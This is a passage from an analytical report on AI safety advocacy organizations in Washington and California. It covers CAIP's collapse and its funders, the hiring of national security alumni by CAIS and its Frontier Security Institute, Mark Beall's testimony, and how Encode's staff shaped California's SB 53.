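- **Hardware:** The largest data centers would have to meet security standards and identify their customers, and wholesalers would report sales of 100 or more specialized AI chips in a quarter.
- **Emergencies:** The government could act at once if an AI system was escaping human control or causing a catastrophe.

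CAIP estimated that complying with its bill would cost the industry about $1 billion a year. The group published the bill in April 2024 and revised it a year later to rely more on private auditors, which it hoped Republicans would prefer. CAIP did not ask for a pause in AI development. Green-Lowe wrote that mentioning a pause to aides produced "blank stares" and a quick end to the meeting, while discussing audits got CAIP invited back.

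His long list of achievements doesn't mention a sponsor for the bill. The text outlasted the group and was still on ethanelasky's list of drafts in November 2026. Newer proposals to license independent evaluators resemble CAIP's audit scheme, but there is no evidence that they came from it. Some of CAIP's smaller requests got further. Its priorities for 2025 included whistleblower protection and cybersecurity, and Legis1 reported that summer that Congress had bipartisan legislation to protect AI whistleblowers and a separate bill on AI security. Many groups were working on these subjects, so CAIP may have had little to do with either bill.

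### How the money ran out

In 2024 CAIP could raise money faster than it could hire. Several donors promised six-figure sums after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe estimated that finding a new employee took 80 hours, while raising that person's salary for a year took one hour. He hired on that basis, and the team reached its full size of ten in January 2025.

By then donors were losing interest, and CAIP's funding fell by more than half in 2025. Green-Lowe lists eight institutions and individuals who turned the group down or did not provide funding, including Open Philanthropy; Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors; and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on catastrophic risks. Some told him that other opportunities looked better. Others no longer thought politics was a good way to make AI safer, or had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor choice.

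In May he asked the public for help. One reader gave $10,000, but by June CAIP could not pay anyone and had ceased operations.

### Could the funders judge lobbying?

Green-Lowe spent the group's last weeks writing a seven-post series, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, about why this had happened. He began by arguing that for a good policy idea to become law, someone has to turn it into bill text, take it to congressional offices and keep pressing for it against companies that would lose money.

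He then estimated that US AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. He argued that some research had been necessary, but that by 2025 people knew enough to support basic rules, such as requiring a company to consult an auditor, insurer or regulator before releasing a billion-dollar model. So few people did the political work that many finished ideas had nobody to promote them. He listed eleven of these "orphaned" policies, some several years old.

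Green-Lowe thought funders preferred research because many of them had been researchers. He looked up the grantmaking staff of five major AI safety funders and found one person with definite experience in political advocacy, five borderline cases and ten people with a little exposure, such as an internship. He counted each borderline case as half an expert and each of the ten as 15% of one, for a total of about five. By a similar method he counted 19 researchers.

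The weights are debatable, and Green-Lowe was judging people who had just refused him money. He also didn't count policy research at Washington think tanks as political experience, though some funders surely would. Even so, one clear expert across five funders is a very low count. The numbers don't prove that the backgrounds of the funders' staff caused their preference for research, because funders with good reasons to favor research would also have hired researchers.

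The rejection letters are stronger evidence on this point. Open Philanthropy praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes" and considered its lobbying record too weak, though better than first thought. It did not explain in the letter how it had judged either. Shortly after this decision, Open Philanthropy hired someone Green-Lowe called an actual governance expert. One adviser who helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me."

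Green-Lowe suspected that some of these people were young congressional fellows who were friends of the grantmakers. He based this on private conversations, which outsiders can't check. The circle was small. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had worked at CAIP until February 2024 and had come to think that political advocacy in general was unpromising. Open Philanthropy had warned in 2016 that its own methods could leave decisions to "an intellectually insulated set of people."

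His final complaint was about how funders judged applications. In an earlier job he had run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties, where judges scored each application against published criteria and applicants could see the scores. He wanted AI safety funders to do the same, though they could overrule a score if they explained why. Open Philanthropy published general criteria, but its letter addressed only some of them. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers rated applications from -5 to +5 without agreed standards for what earned a point.

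One grantmaker objected that advocates would game a formal system, for example by filling their calendars with unimportant meetings. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of meetings. That would be hard for an outside funder, who would need to know which aide attended and whether the aide later acted on what was discussed.

### The case against CAIP

A former research fellow at CAIP, who largely agreed with Green-Lowe about advocacy, later put more of the blame on the group itself for hiring too quickly, placing people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacking technical expertise. Staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. People who knew the funders told the fellow that these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy.

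The experience of other groups supports this. Open Philanthropy had funded ARI, so it was willing to pay for lobbying by people it trusted. But ARI was led by a former congressman, had a broader agenda and made milder demands, and it is hard to tell which of these made the difference. Green-Lowe thought that CAIP's main advantage was its willingness to demand binding rules, and that ARI was better placed to promote moderate bills.

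Some funders thought CAIP was too radical, but one manager at the Long-Term Future Fund worried that it was too cautious, and that it would give up honesty for influence by mixing everyday AI failures with the danger of extinction. Green-Lowe pointed to three recent articles in which CAIP had said plainly how worried it was about extinction, but he got no direct reply.

Some critics complained that the bill identified dangerous models partly by how much computation went into training them, a measure that could soon be out of date. The bill would have created an office to revise such thresholds. Green-Lowe argued that a law that became obsolete in a few years could still prevent a disaster before then, which is reasonable as long as the outdated parts do little harm.

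One commenter also objected to the idea of orphaned policies, arguing that a field should propose far more policies than anyone drafts, because many that look promising turn out to be impractical or harmful. On this view, people may have considered an orphaned policy and rejected it. Green-Lowe's list doesn't distinguish rejected ideas from neglected ones.

Funders also worried that a clumsy campaign might make AI safety look like one party's cause, or help pass a poor law. Green-Lowe favored working on Congress partly because it rarely repeals what it passes, but that also means bad laws last. He thought that a few hours of training, staff from both parties and basic politeness would prevent most of the damage. CAIP's mix of lobbyists was a sensible precaution. Nobody who spoke to the former fellow thought the group had done more harm than good.

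The fellow was less worried that one group would use up attention other advocates needed, since a good meeting can make an aide more interested in the subject. But Green-Lowe estimated that a typical aide had only 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI, so a single half-hour meeting with CAIP would use all of it. If he was right, funders had good reason to care which group got the meeting.

Funders were reluctant partly because donations to a 501(c)(4) are not tax-deductible. Open Philanthropy cited this, along with political "sensitivities", as a reason for setting a higher standard. *Stop donating to AI safety research*, which urges individuals to support advocacy, also uses a group's tax status to judge who else will fund it. Some commenters suspected that funders with ties to AI companies did not want effective regulation. That theory fits poorly with CAIP's own history, because one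 of its backers, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic.

Another commenter advised caution about giving to a group that every major funder had refused, since funders often know things they can't say in public. The warning is fair, but the refusals may not have been independent. If several funders asked the same few people in Washington about CAIP, one person's bad opinion could have led several of them to refuse.

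### Professional staff and a few donors

Hiring professionals made CAIP more dependent on its donors. It had started with unpaid volunteers, but by 2025 its team needed $133,000 a month, nearly all of it for salaries and health insurance. Green-Lowe found that idealistic young people would take a job funded for six or twelve months, but experienced lobbyists often had families and mortgages and wanted more security. When CAIP offered lower pay in 2024, the applicants had "serious and obvious problems."

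He also saw no good way to shrink the organization. Waldrip and Forscey already had to cover 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, while Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and OpenAI had 299 federal lobbyists between them in 2024. The two needed colleagues who could draft policy, explain the technology and bring in constituents.

Their experience counted for less with CAIP's donors. Waldrip and Forscey knew congressional aides, who could judge their work but couldn't fund it. Donors saw little of that work, and CAIP could not publicly name the three offices that had accepted its edits. Donors therefore had to rely on what others told them about the group, and lobbyists from outside the movement probably had few friends among those people. A broad base of small donors might have kept CAIP going after its reputation fell, but when Green-Lowe made his appeal, it had about $150,000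 left, enough to pay its staff for roughly a month.

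## The Center for AI Safety: from researchers to defense and intelligence alumni

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco research nonprofit, outlasted CAIP. CAIP and the CAIS Action Fund, CAIS's lobbying arm, each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of 2023, according to Borderlon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying*.

CAIS hired Varun Krovi in 2023 to run the Action Fund. The fund's *Action Fund Team* page describes him as a former Capitol Hill chief of staff with more than 15 years in policy and advocacy. It also credits him with a key role in shaping the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes American chip factories, and a federal framework for managing risk. Both predate the Action Fund, so they are not CAIS achievements.

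The Action Fund also employed lawyers. Nathan Calvin was its senior policy counsel, and Lawfare lists Brian McGrail, a former adviser to the deputy secretary of commerce, as the fund's policy lead and senior counsel. Lawyers from the fund later moved to Encode, and by November 2026 the team page listed only Krovi.

Until then, CAIS had staffed its lobbying much as CAIP did, with a Hill veteran and some policy specialists. The *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* entry on Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles data from other sources, puts the fund's lobbying costs at $490,000 in 2024 and $420,000 in 2025. If those figures are right, the fund spent about as much in 2024 as CAIP had spent in total by March 2025. The entry also says that in 2024 the fund sent congressional offices 15 proposals for adding AI safety measures to defense and general funding bills. CAIS was therefore already trying to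 use the defense bill two years before it recruited a team of former security officials.

### The Frontier Security Institute

In June 2026 CAIS appointed Devin Kim, who came from the AI industry, as president and founded an institute in Washington led mostly by former federal officials. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), describes Kim as an early employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Kim led work there on the tools for post-training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from large amounts of text. He was previously an engineer at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. Dan Hendrycks remained executive director of CAIS.

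The new organization, the Frontier Security Institute (FSI), is meant to explain advanced AI to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, Congress and allied institutions. Its executive director, Isaac "Ike" Harris, spent 23 years as a Navy surface warfare officer and commanded the destroyer USS Ramage. He then advised the secretary of defense on China and technology security, served on the senior staff of the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and became a vice president at Exiger, a supply chain risk company. Aaron Dorshow, the policy analyst at ARI, had worked for the same committee.

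Harris has worked both on Capitol Hill and in national security. If he registered as a lobbyist, he would have to disclose his committee job but not his Navy career, because the disclosure rules cover military service only for generals and admirals.

Jeremy Pelter, the chief operating officer, worked for the federal government for nearly two decades and served as acting secretary of commerce. He had also been deputy under secretary for industry and security, according to *The Team*, a page from a May 2026 preview of the Frontier Security Institute's website. That part of the Commerce Department runs export controls, including those on AI chips. The research director, Aaron Frank, came from RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon. Susan Malandrino, who handles communications, had been a federal contractor and an adviser to the president of the international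 Red Cross and Red Crescent federation.

None of the four biographies mentions effective altruism or an earlier job at an AI safety organization. The institute does have an indirect financial tie to Open Philanthropy, which has given a grant to CAIS, the institute's funder.

### The fellows

In July 2026 the Frontier Security Institute named its first 14 fellows, who serve as advisers. The following tally is based on their short biographies. DARPA is the Pentagon agency that funds advanced research.

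| Background | Number | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 2 | James Olson, Alexander Rubin |
| RAND | 3 | Todd Helmus, Rand Waltzman, N. Peter Whitehead |
| DARPA | 3 | JC Herz, John M. Scott III, Rand Waltzman |
| Uniformed service | 2 | James Olson (Marine Corps), Nicholas Wissel (Navy) |
| Export controls | 1 | Gabriella Carney |
| None of these | 5 | Sara Harmouch, Joseph Mait, Aaron Mannes, E D McGrady, Dennis Murphy |

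Olson and Waltzman each appear in two rows, so the first five rows cover nine people. The other five also work on security. Mait was chief scientist of the Army Research Laboratory, Harmouch and Mannes are counterterrorism specialists, McGrady designs wargames, and Murphy is a doctoral candidate who studies US-China technology competition. Six of the 14 have defense backgrounds under the rule used earlier for ARI's staff, which counts anyone from the Defense Department. No biography lists a job in Congress, so Harris has the most obvious congressional contacts.

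Several fellows know a great deal about China or chips. Olson was a CIA analyst for 34 years and directed work on strategic competition at the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the intelligence agencies. Carney led export control policy on semiconductors and AI across several agencies. Rubin spent ten years at the CIA's China Mission Center, which ITIF's *Alex Rubin* page confirms.

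Fellows are only loosely attached to the institute, though. According to the preview website, most would have their main jobs elsewhere, such as at universities, AI companies or defense contractors. Rubin is also a fellow at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) and the Hoover Institution, and the *Alex Rubin* page of Beacon Global Strategies (BGS), a consulting firm, lists him on its staff. The long list of fellows makes the institute look larger than its staff, and the biographies don't include how much time each person will contribute.

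They also give little idea of what the fellows think about catastrophic risk. ITIF's founder, Robert Atkinson, told members of Congress in April 2026 that he did not think AI was going to kill people, although he wanted the government to fund safety research. Rubin may disagree with him. CAIS seems to have picked its fellows for their experience, so they are less likely to share an ideology than a group recruited from the AI safety movement. Borderlon reported that RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, but that only very weakly connects Open Philanthropy to people who have since left RAND and may never have worked on AI safety there.

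### A different argument for a different audience

Security specialists can argue for controls on AI without mentioning extinction. One of their main concerns is the theft of a model's weights, the numbers set during training that make up most of the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it. *After Mythos*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls for protecting weights from theft and sabotage and considers security at most leading AI companies inadequate. This argument may appeal even to a senator who regards rogue AI as science fiction but wants to keep Chinese intelligence from obtaining an American company's best model.

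Wargames are another way to reach people who distrust abstract warnings. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers during a cyberattack crisis. Over two rounds, they had to respond to criminals using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the government had backed. Officials in such an exercise have to decide what they would do, and they notice which powers or information they lack. The exercise can also lead them to the designer's preferred conclusion, since the designer chooses what goes wrong.

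The Frontier Security Institute also plans to hold closed meetings. Its *Frontier AI Meets National Security* page, on the preview website, argues that antitrust law discourages AI companies from sharing findings with one another, that companies are reluctant to talk publicly about threats involving their own or competitors' systems, and that the government lacks the expertise to keep up. The institute would collect findings from several companies, remove the names and pass on a summary. It also planned a framework for testing models for the Pentagon with Scale AI, Kim's former employer, as well as research on nuclear deterrence and a week-long course for federal policymakers with George Mason University.

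AI companies already brief Congress themselves. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave House committee staff a classified briefing on their latest models, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). An intermediary could compare the companies impartially, which none of them can do. But the plan depends on the companies agreeing to share their findings, and the institute has not named any leading developer that has agreed.

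The natural audience for this work is the armed services and intelligence committees, the House China committee, and the military legislative assistants in members' offices. A former destroyer commander can start a conversation with them more easily than a philosopher or a machine learning researcher can. Other groups are interested in the same people. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed national security practitioners about AI (Verman and Karlen, 2026, *IST Convenes Industry, Government, and Researchers on AI and National Security*).

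The Frontier Security Institute does not consider this work lobbying. It uses the phrase "Translation, not lobbying" on its *For AI Researchers* page, and says on its *Frequently asked questions* page that independence keeps officials from mistaking its analysis for advocacy. The distinction has some basis in tax law, which treats such briefings as education. But choosing which dangers to explain can push an office toward particular laws, and such briefings don't have to appear in lobbying filings.

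### Mark Beall and the AI Policy Network

The AI Policy Network, another advocacy group, put former Pentagon official Mark Beall in charge of its lobbying, as president of government affairs, before CAIS founded its institute. When Beall testified in June 2025, the chairman introduced him as someone who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and co-founded Gladstone AI, a consulting firm. Beall has also described himself as a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, which sounds more senior, according to VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*.

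Beall was Gladstone's chief executive in January 2024, shortly before the firm published a report on AI risks commissioned by the State Department. VentureBeat had first interviewed him for a story about effective altruists in Washington's AI security circles. People in this field with defense backgrounds were evidently drawn into the controversy over effective altruism too, though the article does not identify Beall as an effective altruist.

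At the House Select Committee on the CCP's 2025 hearing, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, Beall included a warning about loss of control in an argument about China. He said the United States was in two races. One was the familiar competition with China for commercial, military and political advantage. The other was a race toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time", because people might lose control of very advanced systems no matter who built them.

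His recommendations came under three headings:

- **Protect:** Stop China from stealing, buying or smuggling American technology. Beall cited an estimate that smugglers had brought about 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth $2 billion, into China in one year.
- **Promote:** Spread American AI at home and abroad, partly through deregulation, and get it to soldiers and intelligence officers faster.
- **Prepare:** Set up a classified program to test models for loss of control and use as weapons. If uncontrollable systems appeared imminent, hold narrow talks with Beijing about limits that each side could verify.

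The first two would have been unremarkable from almost any defense analyst. They gave Beall a way to raise the third with a committee that had come to talk about beating China. The third contained most of what an AI safety group would want. When Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked about a ban on state AI laws, Beall agreed that thousands of state bills would slow American companies down. But he said that voters wanted safeguards and that the best outcome would be federal rules combined with preemption of state laws. He warned that an accident could lead to excessive regulation later, as he thought had happened with nuclear power.

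### Access to Republicans and security officials

Beall's testimony is the clearest evidence that a security background helps advocates get access to lawmakers. A Republican-led committee called him as one of three witnesses, and its chairman, John Moolenaar, asked him about the Chip Security Act, which Moolenaar had introduced. That let Beall support a Republican's bill on the record a few minutes after warning about superintelligence. CAIP also got meetings with both parties, but it was promoting a licensing bill that few Republicans were likely to want.

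The committee might have listened to these warnings anyway. Before Beall spoke, the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, had shown a clip from *The Matrix* and talked about AI escaping human control. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic with no defense career, also testified, and he too called for government testing of models. Beall's background may have made the subject more respectable among Republicans, but one hearing isn't enough evidence to separate that from the effect of his argument.

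Members of Congress with military experience don't always need the security argument. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes an April 2026 roundtable held by a House Oversight subcommittee, in which Beall took part. Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". According to the same account, Beall warned that Congress could lose the country's competitive edge by failing to act on national security. Advocates who assume that Republicans will only listen to arguments about China could end up more cautious than the Republicans in discussing AI's dangers.

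FSI's access is harder to assess because the institute is only six months old and has not published a record of its meetings like CAIP's. Harris and Pelter presumably know many of the people they want to reach.

### Could it feed an arms race?

The most serious objection to the security argument is that it encourages the race that safety advocates fear. Beall warned of losing control of AI, but in the same testimony he called for "acceleration" and for a military that could become twice as lethal at half the cost. He treated the commercial race and the race to superintelligence as separate, but both involve the same companies, chips and models, so money spent to win the commercial race will probably speed up the race to superintelligence too.

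Beall answered that relative speed matters more than absolute speed, so the United States could move carefully and stay ahead if it also slowed China down. That would require effective export controls, but his own figure for smuggled chips suggests that smugglers were evading them on a large scale. Thomas Mahnken, a defense scholar who testified alongside him, supported the controls but expected China to improve despite them.

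Mahnken also used the rivalry to argue for speed. He warned that the United States could lose if it let fear slow it down, and worried that too much of the conversation about AI was about what could go wrong. A legislator could accept everything Beall said about China and still side with Mahnken and vote against new safety rules.

Some security analysts have tried to combine the two goals. A RAND strategy summarized by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473* would have the United States seek geopolitical advantage while ensuring that humanity survives the arrival of superintelligence with control over its future. It recommends investing in AI safety and in technology for verifying international agreements. The strategy is good evidence that some security experts care about more than winning. It offers less guidance when the goals conflict, for instance if a six-month delay for testing would let a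 Chinese company catch up.

The Frontier Security Institute's preview website was more optimistic. According to its *For National Security Leaders* page, AI adoption and American strategic advantage reinforce each other, and the hard part is doctrine, procurement and operations. Safety researchers would also want to ask whether some systems are too unreliable to use at all. The site's page for researchers allows for that question by mentioning decisions about how the military fields AI "or whether it does".

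### Other harms, and advice to the military

Borderlon reported that critics of AI safety groups were already complaining in early 2024 that talk of extinction drew attention away from job losses and discrimination. A focus on national security could make this worse, because officials in a wargame about stolen models have no reason to discuss an algorithm that unfairly rejects job applicants.

CAIS as a whole has kept a broader focus. *CAIS Newsroom* lists a dashboard that estimates wages lost to AI in each state and three campaigns to involve online creators, the music industry and Hollywood. Six days after announcing FSI, the Center for AI Safety (2026) named Rochelle Nadhiri, a former communications executive at the trading company Robinhood, as head of public engagement. CAIS now has, in effect, one team for security officials and another for the public. ARI covers a similar range within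 one organization, under a president who was a senior Pentagon official.

FSI wants AI companies to trust it as neutral, but its parent has published a statement titled "Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company" ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Anthropic might hesitate to share sensitive findings with an institute that CAIS funds, especially since CAIS's president came from a competitor. FSI says it has independent leadership and editorial standards, which may be true, but it still has to convince the companies.

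The Frontier Security Institute (FSI) could also turn into a military consultancy. Its preview website offers help with mission planning, rules of engagement and buying AI systems, and its fellows may do procurement work and advise federal agencies. FSI promises "no contracting incentive" on its page *Built for the decisions that actually get made*, but that is hard to reconcile with allowing fellows who may work for defense contractors. Herz and Scott are also listed as current advisers to DARPA on commercial matters. If FSI came to depend on the Pentagon for access or income, it would find it harder to tell the Pentagon not to use a system.

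There is a reasonable case for giving such advice anyway, since the armed forces will use AI whether or not safety groups approve, and people who understand how models fail could prevent accidents. But military customers may not want what safety researchers want. At the April roundtable, Representative John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action on moral grounds. A safety researcher might see some refusals to follow orders as a useful safeguard.

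Secrecy is another drawback. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) criticizes technology leaders for presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe. The essay is not about FSI, but a similar complaint could be made about private meetings between AI companies and security officials, because the public can't check what either side says. Classified testing would at least give the government its own evidence about the models, though it would give voters none.

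### No law that can be traced to these hires

Neither CAIS's security recruits nor Beall can yet be credited with a legislative result. The Chip Security Act was already before Congress when Beall endorsed it, and Krishnamoorthi was already working on his AGI Safety Act, which would require advanced AI to comply with human laws and values. On the day of the hearing, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced a separate bill to keep Chinese and Russian models out of the federal government, so they must have written it beforehand. The Action Fund's 15 proposals came two years before FSI's staff arrived, and Longterm Wiki lists none that became law.

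One later bill looks like the kind FSI might influence. In October 2026, senators from both parties proposed that the secretary of defense set new reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The subject matches the institute's expertise and the timing fits, but no documented link between FSI and the bill has turned up. Better evidence would be a sponsor thanking FSI or bill text that followed one of its papers. CAIP, by comparison, could point to three sponsors who had quoted it.

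## Encode: a student movement that hired lawyers and legislative staff

Encode is an advocacy group with ten staff, mostly in Washington. It began in 2020 as a network of high school students called Encode Justice, and it helped organize the 2025 letter from state legislators against a federal ban on state AI laws. Unlike CAIP or CAIS's security recruits, Encode is credited with a law, California's SB 53, whose official record lists it as a sponsor. Its founder is still president, but lawyers now do much of the detailed work, and Encode has since hired the legislative aide who handled the bill in the state senate.

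### From bail algorithms to frontier AI

Sneha Revanur started the group in July 2020, when she was a 15-year-old high school student in San Jose. The Williams Record's *Sneha Revanur '26, founder of Encode Justice, advocates for youth voice* traces her interest to an article about racial bias in software used by the criminal justice system. She volunteered in the campaign against Proposition 25, a ballot measure to replace cash bail in California, and noticed that few young people were involved.

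Under the measure, judges would have had to use an algorithm that predicted whether a defendant would be rearrested or skip trial, according to Vice's *California Bill Would Mandate Crime Prediction Algorithms Instead of Cash Bail*. A defendant with a high enough score would have stayed in jail, with no chance to pay for release. Judges could have overridden the score, but experts told Vice that judges who overrode existing tools usually did so to lock people up.

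*About Me*, an early page on Revanur's website, listed the group's concerns as bias, discrimination and surveillance. She told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism, that she had expected AI to be less capable than people believed, so that courts and employers would trust it too much. Her worry at the time was almost the opposite of the one that drives most AI safety groups. Friends tried and failed to persuade her to take more powerful systems seriously.

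OpenAI released ChatGPT during her first year of college, and using language models every day convinced her that she had badly underestimated what AI would be able to do. By October 2023, the group's public positions reflected her new view. Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), a letter to congressional leaders, asked for a federal licensing system that would check AI models not only for bias and manipulation but also for loss of control and help with making weapons of mass destruction. Developers would have to show that an advanced system was safe and fair before releasing it. CAIP made a similar demand in its model bill six months later.

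At first the group added frontier AI risk to its older causes. *AI 2030* (Revanur, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) made 22 recommendations to governments and companies. The recommendations included labels for AI-generated content, audits of algorithms for discrimination, a global retraining fund, a treaty against fully autonomous weapons and an international authority to set safety standards for the most general AI models. The five authors were aged 19 to 22.

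The older causes have since become less prominent. The group had dropped "Justice" from its name by February 2025. On its home page in August 2026, Encode warned of bioweapons, harm to children, lost liberties and AI escaping human control, but did not mention algorithmic bias.

### Why Encode gave up its volunteers

The student network grew quickly. The Williams Record counted 600 students in 40 countries, the October 2023 letter claimed nearly 900 members, and *AI 2030* claimed a thousand. The group could get many of them to phone a member of Congress. When CAIP closed, it was paying an organizer to build a similar network.

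Revanur nevertheless decided the network wasn't worth the effort. She said it was very hard to motivate unpaid high school and college students, and harder still to turn their work into political results. *AI 2030* had asserted that the group's thousand members represented millions of young people worldwide, but by 2026 she thought it almost impossible to claim to be the voice of the people on AI, because opinions vary so much and many people haven't settled on one.

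Encode now works through groups that already have a stake in the subject. Its allies against federal preemption include mothers who blame AI companions for their children's deaths, Nashville singers and Hollywood actors who fear voice cloning, and social conservatives. Adam Billen, one of Encode's two executive directors, runs monthly calls for hundreds of these allies. Revanur accepts that it's fair to worry that people with so little in common may agree only on the mildest demands. She says it's easier to unite them against a bill than for one, and that Encode turns down proposals that go too far. When a partner wants support for a children's safety bill, for example, Encode's general counsel checks how it would affect free speech.

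### The people it hired

Encode had only three full-time employees in October 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). Revanur wasn't one of them because she was still in college. By July 2026, Encode's staff page listed ten people, seven of them in Washington, two in California and one in Boston.

The founding generation still runs the group. Revanur is president, and the executive directors, Billen and Sunny Gandhi, were two of her co-authors on *AI 2030*. Neither came from a political career. Gandhi studied computer science and held technical jobs at NASA, Deloitte and a nuclear energy company, and Billen's biography lists his degree but no earlier employer. The group's legal and legislative experience came from people they hired.

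Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, has a law degree and a master's in public policy from Stanford. He spent a year as a technology policy fellow with the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to Encode's *Nathan Calvin*. He then joined the CAIS Action Fund, where he led its work with Encode and State Senator Scott Wiener on SB 1047, an earlier and stricter version of California's AI safety law. He moved to Encode in 2024, two years after law school, according to an article quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*.

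Brian McGrail, the senior policy counsel, also came from the CAIS Action Fund. Before that he advised the deputy secretary of commerce, clerked for two federal judges and litigated in private practice. The Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the federal government and which Encode wants Congress to fund properly. Clerks help judges research and write their opinions, so McGrail has probably seen how a court treats a badly worded statute, which is useful when drafting rules that companies may challenge.

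Seve Christian, who directs California policy at Encode, worked in the state legislature for seven years and was the lead aide on SB 53. Encode seems to recruit people it has negotiated with, since Christian and Calvin had both dealt with the group on a bill before joining.

The rest of the staff have more varied backgrounds. Claire Larkin was chief of staff at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and Ben Snyder researched biosecurity policy. Jesse Rothman ran a task force on AI at the Council on Criminal Justice, work close to Encode's original focus.

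The group has little experience in Congress. Only Calvin has worked there, through a one-year fellowship. Revanur has said that technology companies' lobbyists have known legislators for as long as 15 years, while Encode has been lobbying for only a couple.

Encode's job advertisement *Director of Federal Affairs* is an attempt to fix this. It asks for three to ten or more years of experience in lobbying, a senior congressional job or the executive branch, along with "deep DC relationships". Candidates must know how to use the annual defense and spending bills, but understanding AI or technology policy is "preferred, but not required". The salary is $175,000 to $210,000, with more for a former chief of staff, committee staff director or chief counsel. Encode is willing to pay extra for contacts and seniority but not for technical knowledge, which fits what Bertrand and colleagues found about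 the price of lobbying contracts.

The undated advertisement mentions New York's RAISE Act but not the Illinois law of July 2026, so Encode probably wrote it in the first half of that year. The group had already had some success with the bills named in the advertisement. On its home page, Encode claims credit for a provision in the 2025 defense act making it US policy that only a positive action by the president can launch a nuclear weapon. It also claims credit for language directing DARPA to study the reliability of AI before deploying it.

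### What youth, law and legislative work were each good for

Revanur's age attracted reporters, who called her the Greta Thunberg of AI. By 2024 she had been the youngest person on TIME's first list of influential people in AI and the youngest at a White House roundtable with Vice President Kamala Harris, according to Encode Justice's *Sneha Revanur*. *AI 2030*, a list of 22 recommendations, got attention that older, unknown policy analysts would have struggled to attract. The Washington Post and CNN covered it, and its signatories included Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

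Youth also gave the group some moral standing. According to American Kahani's *AI With a Cause*, Revanur testified to the California Senate in April 2024 for a bill that she said would ensure a safer future for "my generation". A paid industry lobbyist can't easily answer that. But her age had no bearing on whether a particular clause would work, so it helped more in getting a hearing than in negotiating. The advantage was also temporary. In early 2025 Encode still called itself the leading global youth voice on AI, but by August 2026 it called itself only "a small advocacy team" on its home page.

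Lawyers were more useful once a bill had been drafted. While California was deciding on SB 53, OpenAI asked the governor's office to treat a company as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined an international framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Calvin told Goldman that the proposal, which sounds like a way to avoid duplicate paperwork, could have exempted OpenAI and other major developers from the bill's main requirements.

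Legal staff also let Encode act outside the legislature. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, planned to restructure its business as a for-profit company, and Elon Musk, one of its founders, challenged the plan in court. In early 2025 Encode filed an amicus brief, a submission from someone who isn't a party to a case, supporting some of Musk's arguments. It also helped lead a campaign called Not For Private Gain. Encode says this work helped preserve OpenAI's nonprofit governance and get more money for its foundation. But Revanur described Encode as part of a chorus of critics, and Delaware's attorney general had carried out her own review.

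The brief exposed Encode to legal demands from OpenAI. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home with a subpoena from the company for his private communications about SB 53. According to Krietzberg (2025) in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, OpenAI described its subpoenas as routine fact-finding in the Musk case. Because Encode had so few staff, Calvin, its general counsel, was both a target and the person who had to respond. He said Encode would hand over no documents because Musk did not fund it.

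Christian knew how to get a bill through Sacramento. According to Capitol Weekly's *Rising Stars*, they started in 2017 with a fellowship in an Assembly member's office, then did a second fellowship and worked for the legislature's LGBTQ caucus before joining Wiener's personal office, where they became legislative director. They had studied comparative religion and gender studies, not computing. Wiener said that Christian learned the subject fast enough to run briefings on it while also negotiating with groups interested in the bill. Encode takes the same view in its federal advertisement, that someone who knows the process can learn about AI on the job.

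A former aide remains useful after a law passes. Revanur said the critical question in California and New York is now whether the offices enforcing the new laws will have enough money and expert staff. Christian knows what the negotiators intended by each part of SB 53 and presumably knows many of the officials involved.

### Who did what on SB 53

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its author, and an outside organization can be its sponsor. Revanur said that sponsors help negotiate the details, which advocacy groups in other states usually don't do.

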